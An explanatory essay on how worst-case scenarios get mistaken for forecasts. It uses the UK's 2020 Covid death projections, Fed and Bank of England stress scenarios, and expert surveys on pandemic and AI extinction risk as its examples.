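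The slide showed four curves. The one that passed 4,000 deaths a day came from Public Health England and the University of Cambridge, and the others came from Imperial College London, the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine (LSHTM) and the University of Warwick. The Cambridge peak was almost double the next highest, and the other three peaks were within about 20% of one another. Without the Cambridge curve, the slide would still have shown a peak of roughly 2,000 deaths a day, about twice the first wave's peak in April.

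The slide omitted the assumptions. Vallance gave them three days later, when MPs questioned him and Whitty for the Science and Technology Committee's *UK Science, Research and Technology Capability and Influence in Global Disease Outbreaks* (2020). The modellers had been told to assume a reproduction number between 1.3 and 1.5, perhaps rising by 10% in winter. Bell pointed out that the government's own estimate, published the day before the press conference, was 1.1 to 1.3. The difference looks small, but over ten rounds of infection, and ignoring immunity, the middle of each range gives:

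At 1.4: 1.4¹⁰ ≈ 29 times as many new infections

At 1.2: 1.2¹⁰ ≈ 6 times as many

Neil Ferguson, who had led the work on Report 9, told the Science Media Centre that the assumptions behind one of the graphs shown at the Downing Street press conference were meant to be pessimistic. The "up to 4000 deaths a day" scenarios were preliminary work towards a new planning scenario, and the teams had also assumed that the local restrictions then in force, known as tiers, would have minimal effect.

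### A planning figure used as an argument

Critics often treated three complaints about the slide as one, though each would have been a fault on its own. They said that the slide used a planning scenario to justify a policy, that its curve was out of date, and that nobody outside government could check it.

After the slides, Johnson told viewers that no responsible prime minister could ignore "the message of those figures" (Johnson, 2020, *Prime Minister's statement on coronavirus (COVID-19)*). He warned of what would follow if the lines grew "in the way they could and in the way they're projected to grow". "Could" fits a worst case and "projected" fits the shorter-term graphs that Vallance had also shown, but viewers could not tell which lines Johnson meant.

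A hospital manager deciding how many beds to prepare may want the pessimistic curve, but someone deciding whether to close every pub in England also needs to know what will probably happen if they stay open. Greg Clark, who chaired the committee, noted that the health service had coped with the April peak of about 1,000 deaths a day, so the difference between 1,000 and 4,000 was "quite material". Whitty thought deaths would probably stay below the top curve but that a return to the April level was "entirely realistic".

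Whitty also told the MPs he had never used projections more than six weeks ahead when advising ministers. Jeremy Hunt, a former health secretary, wondered why a graph that was not reliable enough for ministers was good enough for the public. Vallance then said the prime minister had seen the graph too.

Vallance defended the advisers by saying that they wanted to share the modellers' work openly, and that he had told viewers to concentrate on the six-week projections. Whitty complained that the committee kept asking for more data and then objected to getting too much, but he accepted that people misread extreme projections as "This is what is going to happen". The capital letters on the slide had not prevented this. Some of the people who knew the label best also used it carelessly. Vallance referred to "the forecasting from the NHS" during the same hearing, and the Scottish MP Carol Monaghan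 told him that the public could hardly tell scenarios from predictions when he used the words interchangeably.

Vallance also took some credit for an earlier scenario. On 21 September he had shown that if infections kept doubling, there would be about 200 deaths a day by mid-November, and had said that this was not a prediction. Deaths reached that level by the end of October. He told the MPs that the numbers had turned out "just about exactly" right, but admitted that this was because infections had started from a higher level, not because they had doubled as assumed. The scenario can't count as a successful forecast, because he hadn't presented it as one.

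Even without the 4,000 curve, the government had a good case for acting. England had 536 Covid patients in hospital on 7 September and more than 10,000 on 3 November, so the number had doubled about every two weeks. "You do not need too much modelling," Whitty said, to see where that was going. James Naismith, the director of the Rosalind Franklin Institute, predicted around 500 deaths a day within two to three weeks, and more than 1,000 before Christmas if the government waited to see whether the tiers worked. Sir David Spiegelhalter, a statistician whose work on communicating risk Whitty had praised, was "very unimpressed" by the graph but thought the situation justified "radical action".

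### A curve that was three weeks old

The Cambridge scenario was already wrong on the day Vallance showed it. Howdon and Heneghan (2020), in *SAGE models overestimation of deaths*, measured the curves on the slide and compared their values for 1 November with the real figure, which was averaging just over 200 deaths a day:

| Modelling team | Deaths on 1 November in its scenario |
|---|---|
| Public Health England and Cambridge | 1,000 |
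| Imperial College London | 486 |
| LSHTM | 266 |
| Warwick | 234 |

Ferguson said that hospital admissions were doubling every 17 days. At that pace, daily deaths would take about 39 days to rise from 200 to 1,000, so the Cambridge curve was more than five weeks ahead of the actual death toll. A worst case redrawn on 31 October could still have been frightening, but it would have had to start from 200 deaths a day.

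Howdon and Heneghan concluded that the two higher models had "already proven to be invalid". That goes a little too far, because the slide's figures applied only if policy did not change, and the tiers had begun in mid-October. But deaths lag infections by several weeks, so the tiers can't explain much of a fivefold gap by 1 November. Vallance denied that the Cambridge model was "discredited" and said the scenario could plausibly happen. By then, deaths could still plausibly reach the scenario's peak, but not on the dates it gave.

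Newer figures were available from Cambridge's MRC Biostatistics Unit, which regularly published projections of deaths. On 12 October it projected 588 deaths for 30 October, and on 21 October it projected 324 for 31 October. The BBC reported in *Covid* that the government knew at the time of the briefing that actual deaths were about a quarter of the curve's value, and that the modellers had replaced it with a lower estimate. The BBC also called the curve "a forecast", so its readers learned that the number was too high but not that it was meant as a pessimistic scenario.

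The old curves appeared again on 4 November, in a briefing for MPs before they voted on the lockdown. This time the UK government (2020) drew a more modest conclusion from them, that deaths "could exceed the peak seen in April" if it did not act.

### The corrected projections and the regulator

The six-week projections that Vallance preferred also contained a mistake. Within a week of the press conference, officials cut the top of the range for deaths in early December from about 1,500 a day to 1,010, a correction covered in City AM's *Government backtracks on Covid death charts used to justify lockdown* (2020). They also cut the top of the range for hospital admissions from 9,000 a day to 6,000, although the central estimate for admissions stayed the same, according to Full Fact. The correction did not affect the 4,000 curve, which was on a different slide.

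According to a note on the amended slides, the problem was with the interquartile ranges, which should contain the middle half of the modelled results. City AM described 1,010 deaths as the "worst-case scenario". If 1,010 is the top of an interquartile range, as the note suggests, a quarter of the results were worse.

The Office for Statistics Regulation, which oversees official statistics, objected to the secrecy in *Why trust and transparency are vital in a pandemic*, published on 5 November 2020. It said Johnson had referred to the reasonable worst case although the government had not shared its data and assumptions "transparently". The government had also published the sources for the slides three days late. The regulator did not rule on whether 4,000 was too high. It asked governments to publish a model's outputs, methods and main assumptions at the same time as they use it in public.

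Without the data, Howdon and Heneghan had to use software to recover the numbers from the picture, so their values are approximate. The day before the vote, MPs questioning Vallance still could not see why one curve was so much higher than the rest. He told them that the assumptions would be published soon, but that the reasonable worst case itself belonged to the Cabinet Office's Civil Contingencies Secretariat and was not his to publish. A version from July had already leaked to The Spectator. Whitty (2020) told the committee in a letter that detailed data and projection models had been published on 4 November, the day of the debate.

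Theresa May, Johnson's predecessor, asked in the Commons whether ministers had chosen the figures to support the policy. Publishing the assumptions on the Saturday would have let anyone see that the curve started too high, though it would not have answered her question.

### A forecast that did fail

In July 2021, just before England lifted most of its remaining restrictions, Ferguson said it was "almost inevitable" that the country would reach 100,000 cases a day. This was a forecast, because he gave the event a probability close to 100% and its condition, an end to restrictions, was met on 19 July. Less than a month later he told The Times that he had been "off", explaining that the Euro 2020 football tournament had artificially raised contact between people, which then dropped quickly.

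The explanation is plausible, but it doesn't excuse the forecast, because the tournament was already public knowledge. If "almost inevitable" means 95%, Ferguson gave the actual outcome a 5% chance, so the result favours an epidemiologist who had said 50% over him by ten to one. Nobody could make the same calculation for the 4,000 curve, because its makers hadn't given it a probability. Full Fact calls the July statement a "projection", which makes a failed forecast sound more conditional than it was.

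### Omicron and the missing mild case

In December 2021 a new variant, Omicron, was spreading fast, and the government's modellers published scenarios for the winter. With no further restrictions, deaths could peak at between 600 and 6,000 a day. The range was wide because the modellers did not know how severe Omicron was compared with the previous variant, Delta, or how much people would cut their contacts without being ordered to. Freedman points out in *New approach needed to avoid Covid data disputes and modelling misunderstanding*, an article for the Institute for Government, that the scenarios' main purpose was to compare the effects of different restrictions.

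Newspapers used the top of the ranges. Freedman quotes the headline "Scientists warn infections could hit 2 million a day", which gave the upper end of the modelled peak in infections. Fiona Fox, who runs the Science Media Centre, had told Full Fact that this happens when a sub-editor reads a range after the science reporter has gone home and picks the bigger number.

Other journalists attacked the modellers for what they had left out. Graham Medley, who headed the modelling group, had acknowledged on Twitter that his colleagues did not model every scenario. Writers who opposed restrictions took this as an admission that the group picked bad cases to scare politicians and the public. Freedman thinks they misunderstood, though he concedes that Medley's wording was easy to misread. The paper gave a tenfold range rather than a single worst case, and a fair reader would not take 6,000 deaths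 a day as its prediction.

The critics still had a reasonable question. If Omicron were so mild that hospitals could cope anyway, a model of that case would not help ministers choose between one set of restrictions and another, so modellers have some reason to skip it. But ministers were also deciding whether to impose any restrictions at all. Suppose these would prevent 100,000 deaths if the variant is severe and 5,000 if it is mild, and the two are equally likely:

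0.5 × 100,000 + 0.5 × 5,000 = 52,500

A minister who sees only the severe case will overestimate the expected benefit by almost half of the 100,000. Modelling the mild case would help only if someone also estimated its likelihood, and the published range gave no probability for either 600 or 6,000 deaths.

### What the Covid inquiry concluded

In its Module 1 report of July 2024, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry raised a different problem with the reasonable worst case. It criticised government planners for relying, in the years before Covid, on a single pandemic scenario, influenza. The 2019 risk assessment gave 820,000 deaths for a flu pandemic but only 200 for an outbreak of any other new disease, a figure officials had based on the SARS outbreak of 2002–2003. The assessment had no scenario between the two, such as a coronavirus that spread like flu.

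The inquiry also found that planners had assumed the illness and deaths in the flu scenario to be "inevitable". They prepared to cope with the casualties and gave no thought to preventing them. The planners, for whom the scenarios were written, had made the mistake that Hine had worried about.

The inquiry agreed with Hine and recommended replacing single worst cases with a wider range of scenarios, "up to and beyond the reasonable worst case". Katharine Hammond, who ran the Civil Contingencies Secretariat from 2016 to 2020, had objected that this would take too many people and that her office "did not realistically have the capacity". Her objection deserves some weight, since each scenario needs its own estimates of likelihood and harm. But a new disease that kills 200 people differs so much from one that spreads like flu that planners needed an extra scenario.

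The inquiry wants planners to give less weight to likelihood, which is more debatable because they need some estimate of the odds to decide how much to spend on a risk.

Worst-case figures can also fail to prompt action. Baroness Hallett, the inquiry's chair, said in its November 2025 findings on political decisions that all four UK governments had known in early 2020 that up to 80% of the population could be infected in the reasonable worst case. She called February a "lost month", according to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry*. The first of the inquiry's lessons for future emergencies, reproduced in East Devon Watch's *Covid Inquiry* (2025), is to plan for several scenarios before and during an emergency.

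The government has since changed some of its planning. The pandemic entry in the 2026 risk register covers "disease X", an unknown pathogen, rather than flu alone, and according to the accompanying guide, the share of people who fall ill could be higher or lower than the scenario's 50%. The UK government's reply to the inquiry's findings on decision-making also describes new guidance on who takes charge in an emergency that affects the whole country. The register still describes each risk through its reasonable worst case.

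## Bank stress tests and the Bank of England's Brexit scenarios

Every year the US Federal Reserve publishes a detailed scenario for a hypothetical recession, which it uses to test banks. Newspapers rarely mistake the scenario for a prediction, although its figures are as alarming as many that they do treat as predictions. The Bank of England tests British banks in much the same way. But when it published worst-case figures for Brexit in November 2018, a journalist asked its governor whether he was trying to frighten people.

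### How a supervisor tests a bank

A bank's *capital* is roughly the part of its money that belongs to shareholders, and it absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Supervisors measure it against the bank's *risk-weighted assets*, in which safer assets count for less. The Levy Economics Institute's *Smoothing the Stress Test* (2026) gives the American weights as 0% for government bonds, 50% for most mortgages and 100% for most loans to companies.

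Suppose a bank has $100 billion of government bonds, $100 billion of mortgages, $50 billion of company loans and $12 billion of capital:

Risk-weighted assets = 0 × 100 + 0.5 × 100 + 1 × 50 = $100 billion

Capital ratio before = 12 / 100 = 12%

The supervisor then sets a severe recession and estimates what it would do to the bank. Say that homeowners default on $3 billion and companies on $5 billion, while the bank still earns $4 billion from its other business. If its risk-weighted assets stay the same:

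Capital ratio after = (12 − 3 − 5 + 4) / 100 = 8%

The American minimum is 4.5%, so the bank passes. The same calculation can be run backwards to find the losses that would bring the bank down to the minimum, which are $11.5 billion. The actuaries' figure of a 50% loss of GDP came from this kind of backward calculation.

The Fed also uses the result to decide how much capital the bank must hold in normal times. The bank's *stress capital buffer* is the fall in its ratio plus a year's dividends, with a minimum of 2.5%. With dividends of $0.5 billion, the invented bank's buffer is 4 + 0.5 = 4.5%, so it needs a ratio of at least 9%. Eight banks that regulators class as important to the global financial system need more. A harsher scenario therefore costs banks money, which gives them a reason to read it closely and argue about how harsh it should be.

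### The Fed's recession for 2026

In the "severely adverse" scenario of the Federal Reserve's *2026 Stress Test Scenarios*, investors suddenly become unwilling to take risks. Share prices fall by about 58% over three quarters, house prices fall by 30%, and unemployment rises from 4.5% to 10% by the autumn of 2027. The Fed writes that this scenario and a milder one "are not Federal Reserve forecasts". In its press release, the Federal Reserve (2026) adds that they "should not be interpreted as predictions of future economic conditions".

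The previous year's scenario shows why that warning is accurate. The Federal Reserve (2026) compares the two in its report on the results:

| | 2025 scenario | 2026 scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Peak unemployment | 10% | 10% |
| Share prices | −50% | −58% |
| House prices | −33% | −30% |
| Commercial property prices | −30% | −39% |
| GDP, peak to trough | −7.8% | −4.6% |

The Fed deliberately makes its scenarios more severe when asset prices have risen, and American share prices had gone up by about 41% in two years. Unemployment in them always reaches at least 10%, however healthy the economy is. Reading these columns as forecasts would wrongly suggest that the Fed had become gloomier about shares and more cheerful about GDP.

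The Fed's milder scenario, the baseline, closely follows the average of a survey of professional forecasters. In it, unemployment reaches 4.6% and then drifts down to 4.2%. The Fed says, correctly, that neither scenario is its own forecast. But using the same disclaimer for both hides a large difference between them, because only the baseline is close to what economists expected in early 2026.

The test covered 32 banks. In the scenario they lose nearly $708 billion between them, and their combined capital ratio falls from 12.8% to 11.2%, still far above the 4.5% minimum.

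### Why reporters seldom get this wrong

Several things probably keep these figures from being quoted as predictions. The Fed publishes a new recession scenario every year, so anyone who follows the tests has seen many that never happened. It labels the scenarios the same way each time. Most readers work in or around banking and want to know whether the banks passed.

Coverage of the results in June 2026 fits this explanation. Campbell (2026), writing for bankers, led with the result in *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake*, as did Law360's *Big Banks Clear Fed Stress Tests Amid Capital Rule Overhaul*. Even in a housing trade outlet, Wolak (2026) used the headline *Fed annual stress test finds banks resilient in severe recession scenario*, which doesn't mention the 30% fall in house prices. Global Finance's *US Banks Ace Fed's 2026 Stress Test* (2026) used the most dramatic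 language, calling the scenario a "real estate Armageddon", but it also described it as "hypothetical".

Reporters made a different kind of mistake. Global Finance wrote that the banks remained "at" their minimum capital requirements, when they had stayed well above them. In Turkey, Hürriyet Daily News' *US Fed says large banks in good shape to weather severe recession* reported that the banks had kept more than the minimum "liquidity" (ready cash), which the test does not measure.

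The June stories can't show how much the label matters, because the good results gave journalists something more newsworthy than the recession. The February coverage is a fairer test, because the Fed had released only the scenarios and no bank had yet passed or failed. ABA Banking Journal's *Fed finalizes annual stress test scenarios for large banks* (2026) repeated the statement that the scenarios were not forecasts, Retail Banker International (2026) said the Fed "emphasises" this, and Bloomberg Government's *Fed Unveils Stress Test Criteria as Agency Overhauls Exams* (2026) called them "hypothetical" in its opening sentence. So journalists can repeat the label even when they have no results to report. All three outlets write for specialists, however, and a handful of articles can't separate the effect of the label from that of the audience.

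Public debate about these tests is mostly about whether they are too easy. Vigna (2026), in *Stress testing the stress tests*, wondered after the June results whether the tests were "actually stressful enough". Campbell (2026), in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*, reported that the Fed's board voted 6–1 in September to ask for public comments on its scenarios and models every year and to average each bank's results over two years.

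In the Levy Institute's note, Juan Matias De Lucchi complains more specifically that interest rates fall when unemployment rises in the Fed's scenario, so the banks never face a recession in which rates stay high. High rates reduce the market value of bonds a bank owns, but under some accounting rules the loss doesn't affect its capital until it sells them. If the bonds in the example above lost 8% of their value, the bank would still report a ratio of 12%. If frightened depositors then forced it to sell them all, its capital would fall by $8 billion and its ratio would fall to 4%, below the minimum.

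If De Lucchi is right, people who misread a stress test are more likely to be falsely reassured than alarmed. "Banks can survive a severe recession" is true of the recession the Fed described, but a reader who forgets that condition will think the banks are safer than the test has shown.

### The "disorderly" Brexit

In June 2018 the House of Commons Treasury Committee asked the Bank of England how leaving the European Union would affect the Bank's work. The Bank replied on 28 November with *EU withdrawal scenarios and monetary and financial stability* (2018), 13 days before the British Parliament was due to vote on the withdrawal agreement that the prime minister, Theresa May, had negotiated with the EU.

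It gave two scenarios for a future under May's deal and two for leaving in March 2019 with no deal and no transition period. It named the latter two "disruptive" and "disorderly":

| | May's deal (two scenarios) | No deal, disruptive | No deal, disorderly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP at end of 2023, against the Bank's current forecast | +1.75% to −0.75% | −4.75% | −7.75% |
| GDP at end of 2023, against its trend before the 2016 referendum | −1.25% to −3.75% | −7.75% | −10.5% |
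| Peak unemployment | 4% | 5.75% | 7.5% |
| Peak inflation | 2.25% | 4.25% | 6.5% |
| The Bank's interest rate | Rises gently | 1.8% | 5.5% |

Most headlines used a different figure, an 8% fall in GDP. That is the fall from the economy's starting size, whereas the table compares GDP in 2023 with its forecast level for that year. Suppose the economy starts at 100 and is forecast to grow to 108 in five years. In the disorderly scenario it drops to 92 within about a year, then recovers to 99.6 by the end of 2023, which is 7.75% below the forecast but roughly its original size. In the same scenario, house prices fall by about 30% and the pound by 25%.

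The Bank's economists got such a bad result by assuming that a lot would go wrong at once. In their scenario, Britain loses the trade agreements it had through the EU with countries such as South Korea and Turkey. Its ports can't cope with the new customs checks, which cuts British trade by an extra 15% at first. Investors demand much higher returns for holding British assets.

The modellers also assumed that the Bank would raise interest rates "mechanically" in response to inflation, to 5.5% during a slump, and that the government would introduce no new spending or tax cuts. Elsewhere in the same report, the Bank wrote that its real response to Brexit would "not be automatic" and could go in either direction. Like the no-action scenarios for epidemics, the scenario left out decisions that officials would have been free to make.

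The Bank had good reason to choose such harsh assumptions. Its Financial Policy Committee, which looks after the stability of the banking system, has to prepare for major shocks "however unlikely they may be". It used the disorderly scenario as a stress test and concluded that British banks had enough capital to keep lending through it.

### One condition kept, one lost

On the third page the Bank stated plainly, "This analysis includes scenarios not forecasts", and explained that they illustrated what could happen, "not necessarily what is most likely to happen". It added that the disorderly scenario was not a forecast even for a Brexit with no deal and no transition. The figures therefore depended both on Britain leaving abruptly and on the worst-case assumptions holding.

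Much of the coverage kept the first condition, a no-deal exit, but dropped the second, that everything would go badly. City AM's *No-deal Brexit could result in eight per cent hit to UK economy* mentions only the first in its headline, although the article lists many of the assumptions. Foster and Freeman (2018), in *Bank of England 'preparing for the worst'* for the Scottish magazine Holyrood, began by saying that a no-deal Brexit could cause a bigger slump than the 2008 crash. Leaving out the second condition makes the slump look more likely, because Britain could have left without a deal and fared less badly.

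Other reports were more careful. Euronews (2018) attached the 8% to a "disorderly" no-deal Brexit and called it the worst case. Chu (2018) did the same in The Independent, but gave the 30% fall in house prices as "a third". The Irish Times' *Brexit* also referred to a "worst-case Brexit scenario" in its opening sentence. *Bank of England Brexit Warning Sparks Controversy* (Gard, 2018) used the strongest wording, saying that a disorderly Brexit "would trigger" the worst slump since the Second World War. It also described the 8% as a drop in "economic growth", confusing GDP with its growth, an error The Guardian had to correct in its story about the actuaries.

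Journalists generally reported these figures more carefully than they did the actuaries' figure of four billion deaths. Most wrote "could", and several wrote "worst case", but the Bank was still accused of scaremongering.

### "Project Fear"

Supporters of Brexit used the name "Project Fear" for official warnings about its economic cost. In the transcript of the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report Press Conference* (2018), Adam Parsons of Sky News opens the questions by asking the governor, Mark Carney, whether he belongs to Project Fear or really expects an "economic catastrophe". Parsons asks Carney to choose between propaganda and a prediction, although a stress test is neither.

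Carney told reporters that the Bank's job was "not to hope for the best but to prepare for the worst", according to Euronews. Earlier that month, he had said at a press conference that the Bank's interest-rate committee did not consider a disorderly Brexit the most likely outcome (Bank of England, 2018).

This fully answers the question of whether the banks are safe. But the MPs who had asked for the report were about to choose between May's deal and the alternatives, so they needed to know what leaving without a deal would *probably* cost.

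The Bank encouraged readers to compare its deal and no-deal scenarios. It drew them on the same charts, and wrote that readers could be more confident about the scenarios' positions relative to one another than about the figures themselves. But it had chosen the two sets in different ways. The deal scenarios represented closer and looser versions of a planned relationship, with time for firms to prepare. Both no-deal scenarios used "worst-case" assumptions about how quickly new trade barriers would do harm. The disruptive one was milder than the other only because the economists had removed four of the most severe assumptions. The gap between the deal and no-deal lines therefore reflects both the cost of having no deal and the Bank's choice of scenarios, and the report doesn't show how much of the gap is due to each.

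### Two scenarios from one bank

That week the Bank also presented its annual stress test for 2018, a scenario that began with a crash in China. In it, British GDP fell by 4.7% and unemployment reached 9.5%, according to the financial news service MNI. The Bank found that this would damage banks' capital more than the disorderly Brexit, even though GDP fell less, probably because more borrowers would lose their jobs and the recession was worldwide. Yet Chu and Holyrood reported the Brexit scenario's lower unemployment figure, 7.5%.

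The Bank had published both with similar warnings, so a missing warning can't explain why they were received differently. Politics is the obvious explanation, since anyone arguing about May's deal could use the Brexit figures straight away, while a crash in China was not a matter before Parliament. The Brexit scenarios were also a one-off, so readers could not remember earlier ones that the banks had passed. Even specialists had not expected such numbers. MNI had told its readers a little earlier that the Bank would explore possible outcomes without "any headline-grabbing point estimates".

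The government had published its own estimates hours before, and readers compared the two. City AM reported that, in the government's analysis, a deal resembling May's would leave GDP 3.9% smaller after 15 years than if Britain stayed in the EU. That is about a quarter of a percentage point less growth a year. The Bank's 8% was a sudden fall under worst-case assumptions, measured from the economy's current size. Subtracting 3.9 from 8 would not give the benefit of a deal, because the figures cover different periods, are measured from different baselines, and only the Bank's is a worst case.

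The Bank probably did not time its report to influence the vote, since the Treasury Committee had requested it five months earlier and had specifically asked about leaving with no deal. The Bank could still have made the report harder to misuse by adding a middling scenario for an abrupt exit. An appendix did include a scenario in which Britain left with no trade agreement after a transition period, but that was a different and gentler event. Britain eventually left in January 2020 with a withdrawal agreement and a transition, so the economic cost of an abrupt exit remains unknown.

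## Expert guesses about pandemics and human extinction

Nobody had seen an abrupt Brexit when the Bank of England modelled one, but its economists could draw on decades of figures for trade, interest rates and house prices. Experts have much less evidence for some other questions. Nobody can look up how often a bird flu virus starts to spread easily between people, or how often a species dies out after building machines more intelligent than itself. An expert who answers such a question with a percentage is stating how strongly they believe something, but readers can easily mistake the percentage for a measurement.

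### Turning a belief into a percentage

Decision theorists define this kind of probability through gambles. Suppose an expert can choose between two bets with the same prize. One pays out if a certain event happens, and the other if she draws a red ball from a bag of 100 balls. If she has no preference when ten of the balls are red, her probability for the event is 10%. Nobody could collect on a bet that humanity will die out, but she can still compare how likely she thinks extinction is with the chance of drawing a red ball.

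Experts often start from the closest available record of past events and adjust it. In *Bird Flu*, a forecaster describes starting at 4%, or about one flu pandemic every 25 years, and lowering it to 3.5% because no avian flu had yet spread between people in the sustained way a pandemic requires.

Another method is to split the event into steps and multiply their probabilities. Suppose AI can kill everyone only if four things happen in turn, and two experts estimate the chance of each step given the ones before it:

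At 50% for each step: 0.5⁴ ≈ 6%

At 80% for each step: 0.8⁴ ≈ 41%

Moderate disagreement about each step produces a more than sixfold difference in the result. Davila Montenegro (2026), in *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, also warns that the uncertainties may be linked, in which case multiplying the guesses can mislead. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) contains a table of this sort, with a row for the AI scientist Yann LeCun that gives the steps probabilities of 50%, 1%, 1% and 1%. The economists add that these values are "numerical illustrations only" and do not come from the people named. Copying the row without that note would wrongly attribute the calculation to LeCun.

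Researchers can also improve how they question experts. Burgman (2026) recommends asking each expert for a lowest, a highest and a most likely value, then showing everyone the other answers and letting them revise their own. The group should be diverse and should agree on what the question means before answering. Cooke (2007) says such methods aim to treat expert judgements like scientific data, under transparent rules, and expects experts to keep disagreeing because they are themselves uncertain. A good procedure removes misunderstandings and careless answers, but it can't make up for the lack of past cases.

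### The bird flu survey of 2005

In October 2005, De Bruin, Fischhoff and colleagues (2006) surveyed 19 medical experts and 17 experts from other fields about H5N1 bird flu. They defined an "efficient human-to-human transmitter" as a virus that could pass through at least two generations of human infections. That definition and the three-year deadline meant the experts were all estimating much the same thing.

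The medical experts' median answer was about 15%, slightly above the "around 10%" that Fischhoff later gave as their general view. The non-medical experts' median was 60%, according to the university's report in Carnegie Mellon Today. The non-medical experts were more hopeful about vaccines, giving the United States a 15% chance of having enough if the virus did begin to spread. The medical experts saw almost no chance of adequate vaccines in that case.

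H5N1 did not start a pandemic in those three years. The medical experts' median implied an 85% chance of that outcome and the other group's implied 40%, so the result favours the medical experts' median by about two to one.

The survey was unusual because many experts at the time would not give a number. Guenter Stertenbrink had spent years asking specialists for the probability of an H5N1 pandemic. In December 2005 he asked the risk communication consultant Peter Sandman, who replied with an essay on "the hunger for a number". Stertenbrink (2005) was still unsatisfied and answered the essay point by point in *Likelihood of a severe pandemic*.

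The public could find the worst case instead. CIDRAP's *Talking about a flu pandemic worst-case scenario*, from an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, pointed out that H5N1 had killed over 60% of the people known to have caught it. A pandemic that infected 30% of the population and killed at that rate would kill 18% of everyone. The experts in the 2005 survey expected a fatality rate of about 15%, which would kill 4.5% of everyone if the same number were infected. CIDRAP advised officials not to imply that the worst case was likely, but a reader who sees the 18% figure without a probability has little basis for judging how likely it is.

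### From pandemics to extinction

Flu pandemics recur, but ÓhÉigeartaigh explains in *Extinction of the human species* that human extinction would take events that have either been very improbable historically or never happened, so any estimate is deeply uncertain.

History does set a limit on the natural risks. *Homo sapiens* has existed for roughly 3,000 centuries. If asteroids, volcanoes and natural diseases had given the species a 1% chance of extinction in each century, its chance of surviving this long would have been:

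0.99³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 1 in 12 trillion

So the natural risk is probably far below 1% a century. The same argument doesn't apply to engineered viruses or advanced AI, because people haven't lived with either for long.

Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, surveyed participants at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction before 2100 was 19% overall and 5% from superintelligent AI. They cautioned that the survey was informal, that people who hadn't replied might have thought differently, and that cognitive biases had probably affected the answers. People who choose to attend a conference on catastrophe are also likely to be more worried than most.

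The best-known single estimate is from the philosopher Toby Ord. In the 2020 book *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six, and the chance of one caused by AI at about one in ten. Ord warned that the figures indicated only the right order of magnitude and that each could easily be three times higher or lower, which for AI gives a range of about 3% to 30%.

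*The Economics of p(doom)* gives Ord's one in six as "the probability of human extinction by 2100", but his estimate was for existential catastrophe. Ord uses that term for the permanent loss of humanity's potential, which could also happen through a collapse or a tyranny that billions of people survive. The paper also converts the one in six to 16.7%, which makes the guess look more exact than Ord meant it to be.

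### What AI researchers told AI Impacts

AI Impacts, a research group in California, has surveyed far more people. For its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), Katja Grace and colleagues wrote to about 4,271 people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. In 2023 they wrote to around 20,000 authors from six conferences and journals. They put most questions to only a random part of the sample so that they could ask more of them.

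| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| People who replied | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | 17% | 15% |
| AI causes extinction or similar: number of answers | 149 | 1,321 |
| AI causes extinction or similar: median | 5% | 5% |
| Humans fail to control AI, causing the same: median | 10% | 10% |

"Or similar" stands for "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reproduces a third version of the question, which covers the next 100 years and also had a median answer of 5%.

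The medians for the two questions are inconsistent, which shows that they are rough estimates. Losing control of AI and dying out as a result is one way AI could cause human extinction, so it can't be more probable than AI causing human extinction by any means. Yet its median was twice as high in both years. Different people answered the two questions, so nobody contradicted themselves, and chance could explain the gap in 2022. Grace and colleagues also suggest a known bias, in which a more specific scenario seems more likely because it is easier to picture.

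The answers also varied widely, which the median does not show. In 2023 the mean answer to the first question was 16.2%, more than three times the median, because a minority gave very high figures. IFLScience mistakenly reported the 5% median as the mean. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* corrects another misreading by explaining that a median of 5% means the researcher in the middle gives disaster a 5% chance, not that 5% of researchers expect disaster.

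### "Half of AI researchers"

By 2023 a more striking version was circulating, that half of AI researchers give AI at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction. In *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*, Sundin names the physicist Max Tegmark, the technology critic Tristan Harris and the historian Yuval Noah Harari among those who repeated it.

The claim could come from either of two questions in the 2022 survey. In the first, which was put to everyone, respondents divided 100% between five long-run outcomes of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. Of those respondents, 48% gave at least 10% to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The second question was about losing control. The median of its 162 answers was 10%, so about half of the people who answered gave 10% or more.

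Either way, the popular sentence leaves out qualifications. Respondents to the first question had to assume that such machines would exist, and "extremely bad" can include futures in which humanity survives. The second question also covered disempowerment, not just death. Both results describe only the researchers who replied.

Sundin's side put the most weight on that last point, though it is less damaging than it sounds. Pollsters routinely describe a whole country from a thousand interviews, and a random sample of 162 gives a margin of error of only about eight percentage points on "half". The main uncertainty comes from the 83% who didn't reply. The true share giving 10% or more could be anywhere from 8%, if none of them would have, to 91%, if all of them would have. Neither extreme is plausible, but narrowing the range requires knowing why people didn't answer as well as how many didn't.

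### The critics and Grace's reply

In January 2024 newspapers reported the 2023 results as a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collected objections from researchers in the field. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the questions. He thought many of them took the risk of extinction for granted, and he objected to having to assume that high-level machine intelligence would be built. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it, because the questions did not specify how AI would kill everyone. Others pointed to the survey's funding from organisations linked to effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as a leading threat to humanity.

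Dietterich's objection about assumptions applies to the question with five outcomes. The direct questions about extinction did not include that assumption, and their medians were the same or higher.

In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace responds to the criticism that the sample was skewed. The 2023 invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and about 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey, so few can have quit because of the extinction questions. The best evidence is that respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%, so the result did not come from people who were already deeply worried about AI.

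This defends the sample well, but it weakens the case for calling the answers expert. If people who can't remember thinking about a subject give the same median as everyone else, specialist knowledge probably has little effect on the number. It may simply be what people write when they mean "unlikely, but worrying". Grace also discusses the suspicion that people unused to probabilities say 5% when they mean something like 0.01%, a figure 500 times smaller.

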